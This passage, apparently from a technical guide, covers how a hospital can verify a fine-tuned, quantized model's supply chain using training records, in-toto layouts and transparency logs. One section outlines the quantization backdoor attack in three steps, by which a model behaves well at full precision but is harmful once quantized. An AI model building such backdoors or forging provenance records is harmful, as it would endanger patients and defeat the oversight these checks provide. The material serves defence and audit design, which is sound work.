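A repeat compares the optimizer's full state, but for the weights it compares only the fingerprint and one random weight. If the system uses 41 vectors for rows of 4,096 weights, an attacker could in theory alter as few as 42 weights without changing the fingerprint. A random choice among 8 billion weights would almost never hit one of them. The formal guarantee is therefore very weak against small, carefully chosen changes, though such changes may be hard to make in practice. Liu and Sharma used optimization to search for hidden changes to a model with 100 million weights, and the fingerprint detected all the altered models they report.

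A more serious weakness is that the checking program runs on the contractor's machine. The security proof assumes a cryptographic guarantee that this program ran correctly, but the fast version relies instead on obfuscation, which makes code hard to understand or modify. Obfuscation has a poor record. Liu and Sharma cite a well-known 2003 design for hiding keys in software, which other cryptographers broke in 2004. They tested their own system by asking an AI agent to forge a record, and the agent failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full professional audit, and a dishonest contractor could spend far longer. Running the checking program in a TEE on a large cloud would probably be safer.

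The record can also help an outsider check whether a particular text was in the training data. It contains a hash of every run of L tokens in each batch, so someone who suspects a text was used can hash it and look for a match. The hospital could use this to confirm that the evaluator's test questions weren't in D.

For medical notes, however, these hashes look dangerous. Neighbouring runs overlap in all but two tokens, so if their hashes are H₁ and H₂, the published formula gives

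H₂ − aH₁ = t₂ − aᴸt₁ (mod p)

where t₁ is the token that drops out and t₂ the one that comes in. Anyone who looks up texts has to know the constants a and p. With about 100,000 possible tokens, a computer can quickly find the pair that fits, and repeating this along the record would reveal the notes. Unless the software adds a secret to these hashes, the hospital should protect the record as carefully as D itself.

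### Evidence for each stage of the hospital's model

F's training run is short enough to repeat in full, so the hospital doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof or Training Witnesses. If the run took weeks, random checks would be more attractive, preferably after a professional audit.

| Stage | Evidence to require | What the hospital still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A full rerun with deterministic settings and a matching digest. If the digests won't match even in honest trials, a TEE in a large cloud that confirms the machine is its own | That D is free of poisoned notes. With a TEE, also the cloud company and the chip makers |
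| Quantization | A rerun in the recorded container on the same type of processor, with a matching digest | The quantization tool |
| Evaluation | A second evaluator who tests Q on the same questions. Scores may differ slightly because of rounding | That the two evaluators don't collude and the questions didn't leak |
| Storage | The digests of Q and the report. No computation takes place, so no other evidence is necessary | The source of the digests |
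| Deployment | On the hospital's own server, a digest check at each load. On a rented server, or to convince a regulator, a hardware attestation with confirmation of who keeps the machine | Its own staff or the cloud company, and for an attestation also the chip makers |

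## Detecting stages that were skipped, reordered or done by the wrong party

Reruns and hardware attestations can support a record, but they can't show that a record is missing. The hospital could have excellent evidence for fine-tuning and quantization and still deploy a model that nobody tested.

### How records link together

The hospital can trace a model backwards by matching the input digests in one record to the output digests in an earlier one. In Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues also put the digest of each input's own record into the next record. With invented digests, the hospital's chain would look like this:

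```
fine-tuning record (digest a64b)
    inputs    B 41d0, D c95a
    output    F 7be2

quantization record (digest 30c9)
    input     F 7be2, with record a64b
    output    Q 93fc

evaluation record (digest f812)
    inputs    Q 93fc, with record 30c9; questions 66b0
    output    report e45d
```

The digest of the earlier record is useful when two records describe the same file. Suppose the contractor signs one record that lists D as the only dataset and another that adds a second dataset. Both contain F's digest, but only one has the digest a64b, so the quantization service has committed to that one. An in-toto record contains only the digests of artifacts, and the verifier connects records by comparing them.

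### Why links alone can't reveal an omission

Suppose the evaluator never tests Q. The chain then has only the first two records, which still link B and D to F, and F to Q, with valid signatures. Q's digest is 93fc with or without the test, because evaluation changes no weights.

A record can refer only to files and records that existed when the operator signed it. A missing record therefore leaves a gap only if something later depends on it. For example, if the quantization record went missing, no remaining record would list Q as an output. Nothing depends on the evaluation record, so its absence would leave no gap.

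Transformations can be skipped in the same way. If someone forgets to run the script that cleans the hospital's exported notes, the contractor trains on the raw export and truthfully lists the export's digest as an input. Every link still matches. The hospital would notice only if it already knew that training should start from the cleaned notes.

The hospital could program its server to refuse any model without an evaluation report. But the hospital sets that rule, and nobody could infer it from the records. A verifier needs such a rule for every stage, and someone has to set the rules before the work starts. Otherwise, whoever writes them can fit them to whatever records exist.

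### What a layout contains

Atlas leaves verifiers to decide which stages they expect, and Spoczynski and colleagues suggest in-toto as a possible way to specify those stages. In in-toto, the project owner (here the hospital) signs a layout that contains an expiry date, a description for human readers, the operators' public keys, a list of stages and a list of inspections, which are commands the verifier runs on the delivered files.

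Each stage has a unique name, a list of keys that may be used to sign for it, rules for its inputs and outputs, an expected command and a threshold. The threshold is the number of operators who must carry out the stage and report the same result. Version 1.0 of the in-toto specification (2023) calls for at most a warning if an operator ran a different command from the expected one, because an attacker with a stolen key can easily fake the reported command.

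The artifact rules do most of the work. In-toto calls inputs "materials" and outputs "products".

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CREATE F | F is an output and was not an input |
| MODIFY F | F is both an input and an output, with different digests |
| DELETE F | F was an input and is not an output |
| ALLOW F | F may appear |
| DISALLOW F | F may not appear |
| REQUIRE F | F must appear |
| MATCH F WITH PRODUCTS FROM fine-tuning | F has the same digest as the F that fine-tuning put out |

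The verifier puts a stage's inputs in a queue and applies the rules from top to bottom, as a firewall does, then does the same for the outputs. An artifact that satisfies a rule such as MATCH or CREATE leaves the queue. Only DISALLOW and REQUIRE can make verification fail. Any artifact still in the queue after the last rule passes, because every rule list ends with an implicit ALLOW *, where the asterisk stands for any name.

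This makes it easy to write a layout that checks nothing. If the digests differ, MATCH only leaves the artifact in the queue, and the layout needs a final DISALLOW * to reject it. In the 2019 paper by Torres-Arias and colleagues, a failed MATCH stopped verification, so a designer who learned the rules there may leave out the DISALLOW *. The specification's own example of a test stage has no DISALLOW *, so records of tests on a completely different script would satisfy it.

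A record signed by the evaluator can also pass verification if it lists no inputs, because MATCH has nothing to compare and DISALLOW * has nothing to reject. The layout therefore needs REQUIRE Q, placed before the MATCH rule that would remove Q from the queue.

### A layout for the hospital

The hospital signs this layout on 1 June 2026, before the contractor starts:

```
expires   2026-10-01
keys      hospital, contractor, quantization service, evaluator

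stage intake              signer: hospital                threshold: 1
    inputs    DISALLOW *
    outputs   CREATE B
              CREATE D
              CREATE questions
              DISALLOW *

stage fine-tuning         signer: contractor              threshold: 1
    inputs    REQUIRE B
              REQUIRE D
              MATCH B WITH PRODUCTS FROM intake
              MATCH D WITH PRODUCTS FROM intake
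              DISALLOW *
    outputs   CREATE F
              DISALLOW *

stage quantization        signer: quantization service    threshold: 1
    inputs    REQUIRE F
              MATCH F WITH PRODUCTS FROM fine-tuning
              DISALLOW *
    outputs   CREATE Q
              DISALLOW *

stage evaluation          signer: evaluator               threshold: 1
    inputs    REQUIRE Q
              REQUIRE questions
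              MATCH Q WITH PRODUCTS FROM quantization
              MATCH questions WITH PRODUCTS FROM intake
              DISALLOW *
    outputs   CREATE report
              DISALLOW *

inspection before-loading
    run       check-report
    inputs    REQUIRE Q
              REQUIRE report
              MATCH Q WITH PRODUCTS FROM quantization
              MATCH report WITH PRODUCTS FROM evaluation
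              DISALLOW *
```

Each name stands for a whole model, dataset or document, which the records identify by its root digest. In-toto allows this because it doesn't require artifacts to be single files. A full layout would also have rules for the training script, the container images and the calibration texts.

At intake, the hospital signs for the digests of B, D and the test questions, so that later stages have something to match. The hub needs no stage because it shouldn't change anything. The inspection compares the Q that arrives from the hub with the Q the quantization service produced.

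The layout lists the stages in order, but the verifier doesn't compare when they ran. The MATCH rules establish the order, since nobody can test Q before it exists. But two stages that take the same input can run in either order. If the hospital wants a privacy review of Q before the evaluation, the layout must make the review's report an input to the evaluation.

### The verification algorithm

Torres-Arias and colleagues give the algorithm as pseudocode. In the hospital's terms, it runs as follows:

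```
 1  if the hospital's signature on the layout is invalid, fail
 2  if the layout has expired, fail
 3  load the operators' public keys from the layout
 4  for each stage in the layout:
 5      collect the records with that stage's name
 6      discard those without a valid signature from a key listed for the stage
 7      if fewer records remain than the threshold, fail
 8  apply the artifact rules to all stages, and fail on any error
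 9  run the inspections
10  apply the rules again, including those for inspections, and fail on any error
11  pass
```

For line 1, the verifier must already have the hospital's public key from a trusted source. It needs no other key in advance, because line 3 reads the rest from the layout. Line 6 accepts only keys listed for the stage being checked, so the evaluator can't sign for quantization.

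Inspections come at line 9 because they run a program on the delivered files. If they ran earlier, the program might open a file that no authorized operator had made. Line 10 checks the rules again because an inspection can create files, for example by unpacking an archive.

Verification added less than 0.6 seconds to software installations on a laptop, and most of that went into checking signatures. For a model, hashing the files takes longer.

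### Four faults

| Fault | Fails at | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody evaluates Q | Line 7 | The evaluation stage has no record and needs one |
| The evaluator tests F, and the hospital deploys Q | Line 8 | REQUIRE Q finds no Q among the evaluation's inputs |
| The evaluator reuses last month's record, for an older Q | Line 8 | MATCH leaves the older Q in the queue, and DISALLOW * rejects it |
| An unlisted service quantizes F and signs for it | Line 7 | Line 6 has discarded the only quantization record |

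An evaluator who tests F might label it "Q" in the record. REQUIRE Q would then succeed, but the hashes 7be2 and 93fc differ, so MATCH would leave the artifact for DISALLOW * to reject.

The reused evaluation may be an honest mistake, like the stale results in the 714 public pipelines. If neither Q nor the questions have changed since last month, the old record passes, which is usually fine. A hospital that still wants a fresh test has to set a separate age limit for records, because the layout's expiry date doesn't apply to them.

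If the authorized service sends F to a cheaper subcontractor and signs the record itself, the record still passes the last check, and the verifier cannot detect the substitution.

#### A complete set of old records

The layout detects an old evaluation mixed with new files, but it may accept a complete old release. Suppose the hospital used the same stage names and keys in May. A dishonest hub could deliver May's Q with all of May's records. These would also satisfy June's layout, because they match one another and in-toto's records aren't tied to a particular layout.

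In-toto's *Security Audit '23* (2023) describes this weakness, which outside auditors found, and suggests giving every stage a globally unique name. If the hospital calls the stage "evaluation-2026-06", line 5 finds no such record in May's set. The name is part of the signed record, so the hub can't change it.

An attacker can also replay an old layout that hasn't expired. An in-toto advisory includes the auditors' recommendation to put a version number in each layout, but the project considers replay out of scope and refers users to The Update Framework, a separate system for distributing current files and keys. The hospital faces little risk of replay because it keeps its own layout, but a clinic that downloads Q and the hospital's layout from the hub would be more exposed.

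### A fault that passes

An authorized evaluator can hash Q and the questions, invent a score of 94% and sign the record without running a single test. The record would still pass every check the verifier makes. Torres-Arias and colleagues call this a fake-check. The hospital can tell from the signature who is responsible, but it needs a second evaluator or hardware evidence to find out whether the evaluation ran.

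It is better to add a second evaluator by defining two evaluation stages, each with its own signer and report, than by raising the threshold to 2. The inspection can then check that the scores differ by no more than, say, one percentage point. The threshold is for operators who report the same result, but two honest evaluators may get scores of 93.8% and 94.1% because of rounding, and their reports would then have different digests.

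An accurate record of a failed test also satisfies the artifact rules, because they compare digests and don't check the score in the report. In-toto stores a command's printed output and exit code as by-products, but the verifier doesn't check them by default. The inspection therefore has to read the report and stop verification if the score is too low.

### Tying the result to the deployed file

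People often read an evaluation report separately from its record, for example on a hub's web page or in a letter to a regulator. A report that describes "the discharge model" could refer to F, Q or last month's Q. So the report should contain the root digests of the model and the questions, and the hospital's check-report program should compare the model's digest with the root digest of the files on disk.

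Newer in-toto formats make this easier. A test-result attestation names the tested artifact as its subject, and the verifier can apply rules to the result. The example for the prototype verifier in in-toto (2023) accepts a test only if the result is "PASSED", the list of failed tests is empty and the record names at least one artifact. The last condition rules out the empty record. The documentation warns against using the prototype in production.

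A guest post published by SLSA (2025) builds on this verifier. The policies it describes resemble layouts but can check the contents of SLSA provenance and other records, and the user can supply values such as a version number when running the check. If the check succeeds, the verifier signs a summary containing the final file's digest, the policy, the digests of the records and the time.

If the hospital runs Q on 40 servers, one machine can do the full check and the others need only the summary. Each server checks the signature, the result, Q's digest and the summary's age. The post gives 24 hours as an example age limit. With that limit, the machine that issues summaries has to renew them every day, or a server that restarts at night may reject the model.

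The demonstration uses synthetic records for a JavaScript package, so it offers little guidance on models. Melara and Kuppusamy (2025) report in *Harnessing in-toto Attestations for Security and Compliance with Next-Gen Policies* that consumers and auditors still struggle to define intuitive policies of this kind.

### Why a test before quantization isn't enough

Quantization always changes a model slightly, so a test of the full-precision model F is only indirect evidence about the quantized model Q. An attacker can make the difference much larger. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) was the first study to show that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

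The attack works because rounding maps many different weights to the same value. If the levels are 0.01 apart, every weight between 0.035 and 0.045 becomes 0.04. The attacker goes through three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to misbehave.
2. Quantize it and work out, for each weight, the range of values that would round to the same level.
3. Train the full-precision model to behave well again, and whenever a weight leaves its range, move it back to the nearest value inside.

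The resulting F behaves well, but rounding its weights still produces the misbehaving model from step 2. In the study, models altered this way wrote insecure code, inserted chosen content into answers and refused ordinary requests. The same method might make a model that writes discharge notes leave out drug allergies.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to the GGUF format. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) uses a training method that pushes harmful and harmless answers further apart, both to plant the harmful behaviour and to hide it at full precision. The attacker in that paper has no control over the model after uploading it. Users trigger the harmful behaviour when they compress the model to run on cheaper hardware.

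In the hospital's pipeline, the contractor would be the attacker, and an honest quantization service would complete the attack. If the layout put evaluation before quantization, F would pass its test and the harmful Q would go into use, even though every record in the chain was true. The layout therefore has to require a test of Q.

Each quantized version needs its own test, because a model that is harmless at 8 bits may be harmful at 4. The hospital also has to watch for quantization at load time, because some of the methods used in these attacks need no calibration texts, and some programs can apply them while reading a model into memory. The quantized weights then never exist as a file, so no manifest covers them. If the hospital loads models this way, the evaluator must test with the same program and settings and record both.

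### Checks between stages

In-toto verifies the steps at the end, when the hospital already has Q. The only weakness the auditors rated high-severity follows from this timing. An attacker could alter a file on its way to an operator so that it takes over the operator's machine. If F arrives at the quantization service in a format that can run hidden code, for example, the code could make the service produce a backdoored Q while the record still lists the digest of the genuine F. The hospital's check would then pass.

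In-toto's preferred remedy is to keep the program that writes the record separate from the one that handles the untrusted file. Operators can also check their inputs before using them. Another post published by SLSA (2025) describes a release process that verifies the source code's attestations before any other step may run. Similarly, at every stage where a pipeline receives an artifact, Atlas checks the artifact's signatures and digest, then the evidence about the run that produced it, and then its history as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

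The tools have also had flaws. One in-toto tool used to read settings from a hidden file in the folder where it ran. An attacker who controlled a stage's inputs could add one and make the tool leave certain artifacts out of the record, so the project removed the feature. CVE's *Improperly Implemented path matching for in-toto-golang* (2021) describes a bug in another version of in-toto that could let authorized operators bypass DISALLOW rules.

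### Retraining and merged models

A layout has a fixed list of stages, but developers often train, test and adjust a model repeatedly until it is good enough. If the contractor makes 20 attempts, the hospital sees only the records for the last one. Suppose a model that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing the evaluation by luck. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The layout doesn't show how many attempts there were, so the hospital should require the evaluator to state in the report how many earlier versions it tested.

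Planned retraining is easier to handle. If the hospital wants a new model every month, it can sign a new layout each time, with new stage names and the previous month's model as an input at intake. Atlas can keep a separate hash tree for each cycle and include the previous tree's root in the new one, so a verifier can follow the model's history across cycles.

A merged model has several parents, so the merging stage needs a REQUIRE rule and a MATCH rule for each one. DISALLOW * then rejects any other model in the record. The hospital may not know how another organisation made one of the parents. That organisation can sign an in-toto sublayout that describes its own stages. The verifier checks the sublayout separately and then treats all of its stages as one.

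The combined record shows only the inputs of the sublayout's first stage and the outputs of its last. If the maker of a medical model adds a dataset in the second stage, the hospital's own rules can't check it, so the hospital should read the sublayout before accepting it.

### Models without records

If B's maker published no records, the layout can only start at intake. When the hospital signs for B's digest at intake, it confirms only which B it chose, not how B was made. If the maker later publishes a sublayout, the hospital can replace this part of intake with it.

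A valid result does not show that the layout itself is secure. The in-toto specification gives the example of a layout with no code review and an untrusted build server, a very insecure design that in-toto would still accept. A regulator should therefore read the hospital's layout as well as the result of the check.

### Emergency releases

Suppose doctors discover in July that Q sometimes writes milligrams instead of micrograms. The contractor can fix F in a few hours, but the evaluator needs three days. Staff will be tempted to turn off the verifier, and they may forget to turn it back on.

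The hospital can prepare an emergency layout in advance. The layout might replace the outside evaluation with a short test that two doctors must sign, and expire after 72 hours. While it is valid, anyone who can get past the weaker test could deliver a bad model, so the hospital should sign the layout only when needed and limit it to one digest of Q. The server must also check the expiry date on a schedule. If it checks only when loading a model, a model that keeps running will not be stopped when the layout expires.

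Returning to an older release is often safer if the fault is new. That release already has a full set of records, but its layout may have expired or its stage names may no longer match. The hospital then has to sign a new layout for it.

### Who may change the layout

Whoever can sign a layout can remove the evaluation stage or authorize their own key for the quantization stage. The contractor may help draft the layout, but the hospital should hold the signing keys. in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* recommends signatures from several project owners, so that one stolen key does less damage. The hospital rarely needs these keys, so it can keep them offline.

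To withdraw an operator's authority, the hospital publishes a new layout without that operator's key. All the operator's records are then invalid under the new layout, including accurate ones. If the hospital removes the contractor's key after a break-in, the current Q will fail its next check. The hospital has to decide beforehand whether to take Q out of service or to have someone else repeat the fine-tuning and sign for it.

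The layout's expiry date involves a similar trade-off. A short period limits how long an attacker can replay an old layout, but a working model would fail verification if someone forgot to renew the layout. The example in in-toto's documentation uses four months.

### Evidence from past attacks

Torres-Arias and colleagues surveyed 30 major supply-chain incidents from January 2010 to January 2019. They asked whether three existing uses of in-toto would have detected each one: at the monitoring company Datadog, in Debian's reproducible builds project, and in a cloud deployment by the company Control Plane.

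| Incidents | Datadog | Debian | Control Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 without a stolen key | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Keydnap, malicious Python package | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| CCleaner, Red Hat | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| NotPetya, Operation Red, KingSlayer | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Total | 30 (100%) | 27 (90%) | 25 (83%) |

Thresholds account for most of the difference. Debian requires several parties to build a package and get the same result, so controlling one build server isn't enough for an attacker. Datadog's packaging threshold would have exposed the three attacks that only Datadog's system detects. Control Plane's deployment has no thresholds.

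These figures come from a theoretical analysis, and nobody repeated the attacks against the three systems. In-toto's designers did the scoring, and one of them worked at Datadog, which got the perfect score. They assumed that the NotPetya attackers had stolen a key, without knowing whether this was true. The percentages also hold only if the victims had used in-toto as the three deployments did and users had refused any product that failed verification.

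### What a stolen key allows

Torres-Arias and colleagues also worked out how the protection weakens as an attacker steals keys. Applied to the hospital's layout, their analysis gives:

| Stolen key | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One of two keys that a threshold requires | Nothing |
| Evaluator | Report a test that never took place |
| Quantization service | Replace Q with a different model, which the evaluator still tests |
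| Contractor | Replace F, with the later stages still to come |
| Quantization service and evaluator | Deliver any model with a passing report |
| Enough keys to sign a layout | Define a new pipeline and approve anything |

Later stages limit the damage from one stolen operator key, but for models that limit depends heavily on the evaluation. An attacker with the quantization service's key can deliver a Q with a secret trigger, and an honest evaluator may well pass it. The hospital can block this attack by repeating the quantization itself and raising the stage's threshold to 2.

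### How far the results apply to models

The 23 incidents that didn't involve a stolen key are the most relevant to models. In-toto would have detected them because files were missing from the records or didn't match them. A digest works the same way for weights as for a program, and a hub that alters Q is like a web server that hands out an altered installer.

Other defences depend on features that models lack. All three deployments would have caught the malicious Python package because a verifier can unpack it and compare the files inside with the original source code. A verifier cannot unpack F and find B and D inside, so the closest equivalent for quantization is to repeat the stage and compare the digests.

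Thresholds also help only when operators can produce identical files. Unless the hospital arranges a deterministic rerun of the fine-tuning, it has little protection against a stolen contractor key. In that respect, the hospital's pipeline is more like Control Plane's than Datadog's.

None of the 30 incidents involved a machine learning model, and attackers may choose different methods against models, such as poisoning the training data, so the range of 83 to 100% does not estimate how many attacks on models a layout would detect. Atlas was designed for models, but there is little evidence that it would detect a skipped stage. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that it would in a written security analysis. Their preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning a small language model called BERT, measured only the overhead that record-keeping adds to training, which they report as under 8%.

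## Keeping the records from being altered, hidden or backdated

The layout check doesn't detect whether a record has replaced an earlier one. Suppose investigators find in August that the container image the contractor used to train F contained a malicious library. The contractor could sign a new training record that lists a clean image, date it 9 June and delete the original record. The signature would be valid because the contractor holds the right key. It could also show one version to the hospital and the other to a regulator, or withhold a record altogether.

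Because training runs are so hard to repeat exactly, Cesarano and Monperrus regard the record as the only authoritative account of how a model was made.

Web browsers had a similar problem with website certificates. In August 2011, someone used a fraudulent certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. According to *Certificate Transparency*, the certificate came from the Dutch company DigiNotar, which had known of a break-in for more than a month. Investigators later counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates. The google.com certificate had a valid signature, and Google had no public list to check for certificates in its name. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, now provides such lists.

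A transparency log helps the hospital in the same way if the hospital accepts only records that come with a receipt, the log operator's signed proof that a record is in the log. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a standard for such logs, recommends this rule because signers can refuse to register some of their records.

| What the signer does | Signatures only | Signatures and a log |
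|---|---|---|
| Replaces a record | The new record looks like the original | Both remain in the log |
| Shows the hospital and the regulator different records | Each sees one valid record | Both can find the two records |
| Withholds a record that the layout requires | The model fails the check | The model fails the check |
| Withholds a record that nobody expects, such as a failed test | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |

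The log protects only the records that someone submits. Chen and colleagues note that tamper-proof logs in general don't specify which events an operator has to record. A receipt also doesn't guarantee that a record is true.

### A tree of eight records

Suppose the log holds eight records. The first five are the hospital's layout, its intake record, and the records for fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation. The last three belong to other users of the log.

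```
                    root
              /              \
            e                  f
         /     \            /     \
        a       b          c       d
       / \     / \        / \     / \
      h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

IETF's *RFC 9162*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's specification for certificate logs, puts a byte with the value 0 before each record and a byte with the value 1 before each pair of digests:

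h₃ = H(0 ‖ record 3), b = H(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)

Without these bytes, someone could present the pair h₃ ‖ h₄ as if it were a record, since it would have the digest b.

#### An inclusion proof

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the log operator gives the hospital h₄, a and f. The hospital hashes its own copy of the record to get h₃ and works upwards:

b = H(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)
e = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)
root = H(1 ‖ e ‖ f)

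The record's position determines whether each digest goes on the left or the right. If the result matches the root the operator signed, record 3 is in the log. The proof is 96 bytes, and the hospital's server can check it offline.

With 2³⁰ records (about a billion), the tree has 30 levels above the records, so an inclusion proof needs 30 digests, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. Each doubling of the log adds 32 bytes to the proof.

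An inclusion proof doesn't show that a record is the latest. If the contractor registers a correction in July, the receipt for the June record remains valid. Birkholz and colleagues want a signer to register corrections under the same issuer and subject names as the original record, so that others can find them together.

#### A consistency proof

Now suppose the hospital saved the root when the log had only six records. That root was H(1 ‖ e ‖ c), because h₇ and h₈ didn't exist yet. To prove that the log has only grown since then, the operator supplies c, d and e. The hospital computes both roots:

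old root = H(1 ‖ e ‖ c)
f = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)
new root = H(1 ‖ e ‖ f)

If both match, the first six records are the same in both trees. Suppose the operator has swapped record 3 for another, which changes b and therefore e. If the operator supplies the original e, the new root won't match, and if it supplies the changed e, the old root won't match.

For this check, the hospital needs only the old root and the number of records, not copies of the other users' records. For a log of 2³⁰ records, a consistency proof has at most 31 digests, or 992 bytes.

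### Split views and witnesses

A log operator who colludes with the contractor could create a split view by keeping two trees that differ only in record 3. The hospital would get all its roots and proofs from one tree, and the regulator would get them from the other. Both trees would grow correctly and pass every check.

The hospital and the regulator could detect it by comparing roots. Witnesses, which are independent parties that countersign a log's checkpoints, make this comparison routine:

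1. The log operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof against its stored copy of that checkpoint.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness countersigns the new checkpoint, adds the time and stores it in place of the old one.

An operator can't get the same honest witness to sign both trees, because no consistency proof connects them. A witness needs to store only one checkpoint per log, so it can serve many logs with few resources. In the key server that Valsorda built, collecting the countersignatures added less than a second. Each countersignature is also timestamped, so a reader can notice if the operator hides recent entries by handing out an old checkpoint.

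A countersignature shows only that the witness itself hasn't seen a split view, according to a post on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs software signatures. On a witness's first visit, it shows even less, because the witness has nothing to compare. Another post on the list warns that if a user and a monitor (someone who reads the log for suspicious entries) trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each group a different tree.

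The two groups must therefore overlap. If there are n witnesses, and the hospital requires k countersignatures while the monitor requires m, the groups share at least k + m − n witnesses. In Valsorda's example, users require 3 out of 10, so monitors need 8.

| Hospital requires | Monitor requires | Witnesses certain to be shared | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
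| 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 | 4 |

Requiring 7 of 10 is much safer than the other two rules, but then registration stops whenever four witnesses are offline.

Independent witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices that volunteers around the world look after. One team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so they are less independent than 15 separately run witnesses would be. TrustFabric also runs cloud witnesses for development and staging, but Transparency.dev lists the team's production witness as still in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes testing and staging witnesses from a separate operator. The hospital could ask the regulator and another hospital to witness its own log.

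### Who reads the log

Witnesses don't read the entries, so if a thief uses the contractor's key to register a record for a backdoored F′, every witness will still countersign the checkpoint. The false record will be detected only if someone who knows what the contractor really signed notices the entry.

*The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a conference talk, recommends naming a verifier for every claim in a log. One of its examples is a public list of the meals a person has eaten, for which the speaker has no verifier to offer. For models, the assignment could look like this:

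| Entry | Who can check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest or training record signed by the contractor | The contractor | A signature it didn't make |
| Layout or intake record | The hospital | A stage or dataset it didn't approve |
| Quantization record | Anyone with F and the recorded container | A rerun that gives a different digest |
| Evaluation report | A second evaluator with the same questions | A clearly different score |
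| Release of an open model such as B | The maker for its signature, anyone for its version number | An unknown signature, or two digests for one version |

The hub that hosts an open model is well placed to look for duplicate versions. But the hub may be the attacker, so a research group or regulator should also run a monitor.

A monitor has to download every entry at least once. Transparency.dev explains that an ordinary log can't prove that a search returned every matching entry, so a dishonest operator could leave a bad entry out of the results.

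Monitoring a public log can be slow. NVIDIA wants to check Sigstore's log, Rekor, for signatures made in the name of AICR, an NVIDIA project for AI infrastructure. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that scanning one day's entries in version 1 of the log would have taken about 50 days. Version 2 lets readers download entries in bundles of 256, which makes scanning about 100 times faster, so a single machine can keep up.

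Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, a free program that checks the Rekor log's consistency and reports new entries under a chosen identity. The contractor can run it as an automated job on GitHub. As of December 2025, a service that would alert subscribers was only a possible next step, so each signer had to set up its own monitor.

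### Logs available in 2026

#### Rekor

The public Rekor log is the easiest choice for an open model, because the model-signing program already uses it and anyone can check the entries. Sigstore planned to make version 2 of the log the default but has kept version 1 for the foreseeable future. Switching to version 2 would break some existing programs, and so will the move to quantum-resistant signatures, so Sigstore may make both changes at once. Version 2 is already in production for anyone who chooses it, and Sigstore's project page describes version 1 as in maintenance mode.

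Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a new log made of static files that are cheap to store and copy. Sigstore periodically starts a new log and freezes the old one. It dropped the search index, and signers have to keep their own records because the log doesn't store them. Registration takes a few seconds. Sigstore announced built-in witnessing as a future feature, but NVIDIA's documentation lists it among version 2's properties, so a designer should check whether current checkpoints carry countersignatures.

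Having two versions also means that monitors can miss a false release. Someone who steals AICR's identity can register one in version 1, where AICR can't keep up with the entries. NVIDIA's verification program accepts receipts from both versions. A project that monitors only version 2 should therefore tell its users to reject version 1 receipts for new releases.

According to Sigstore's documentation, the public service has an availability target of 99.5%, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. During an outage, a pipeline that rejects unlogged records would have to wait.

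#### SCITT

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is the IETF's general design for logs of signed statements. The IETF published the SCITT architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* shows that the programming interface specification was still with the RFC editors in July. Several of the 14 related drafts were on AI agents, but none was devoted to training records.

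In SCITT, a signer submits a statement, and the service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its registration policy before adding the statement to a log and issuing a receipt. The policy is also an entry in the log, so an auditor can check which rules applied at the time. The statement's content can be in any format, including in-toto and SLSA records, but the signer has to put it in a binary envelope called COSE.

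SCITT suits a regulator who needs to collect records from many companies with different tools. The contractor can also register one statement with several services and attach all the receipts, so the hospital and the regulator don't have to trust the same log. But the standard is new, so a designer may have to write some of the software.

#### Private logs and shared ledgers

The hospital can run its own log, for example with Rekor's software, but outsiders have no reason to trust the log unless it has witnesses. Mih (2026) proposes a format for this in an individual draft submitted to the IETF. The operator keeps the digests of its records in a local log and sends only signed checkpoints to outside witnesses. The hospital couldn't later rewrite the log's history, even though no outsider had read the entries.

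Several organisations can also run a ledger together and add entries only when enough of them agree. With a protocol designed to withstand dishonest members, four organisations can tolerate one that cheats, and seven can tolerate two. Some ledgers instead run their members' software in trusted execution environments, which leaves them exposed to physical attacks on processors. A shared ledger makes sense for a group of hospitals that don't want any one member in control. For a single hospital and its contractor, the extra administration is hard to justify when witnesses provide much of the same protection.

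### What the entries reveal

A public log can expose the hospital's business even if nobody publishes a model or dataset. Rekor entries include the signer's identity and, for automated signatures, the repository and workflow. If the contractor names its repositories after its customers, competitors can learn who those customers are. A burst of entries from one company may reveal an upcoming release. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares the log with the databases and storage services connected to it could learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its files.

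Digests aren't fully private either. Anyone can hash B and every other open model, then search a training record for a match. If two contractors list the same dataset digest, outsiders learn that the contractors share a dataset, even without knowing which one.

Mistakes in a log are also permanent. If someone registers a record that contains a patient's name, the operator can't delete it without breaking the tree. The log should therefore contain only digests of records, and the signer should keep the records elsewhere. Version 2 of Rekor works this way for attestations. A signer must save the record before registering its digest, because others can't tell a lost record from one that the signer refuses to show.

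#### Commitments

A commitment hides a digest but prevents its owner from changing it later. The contractor picks a long random number r and registers

C = H(r ‖ digest of D)

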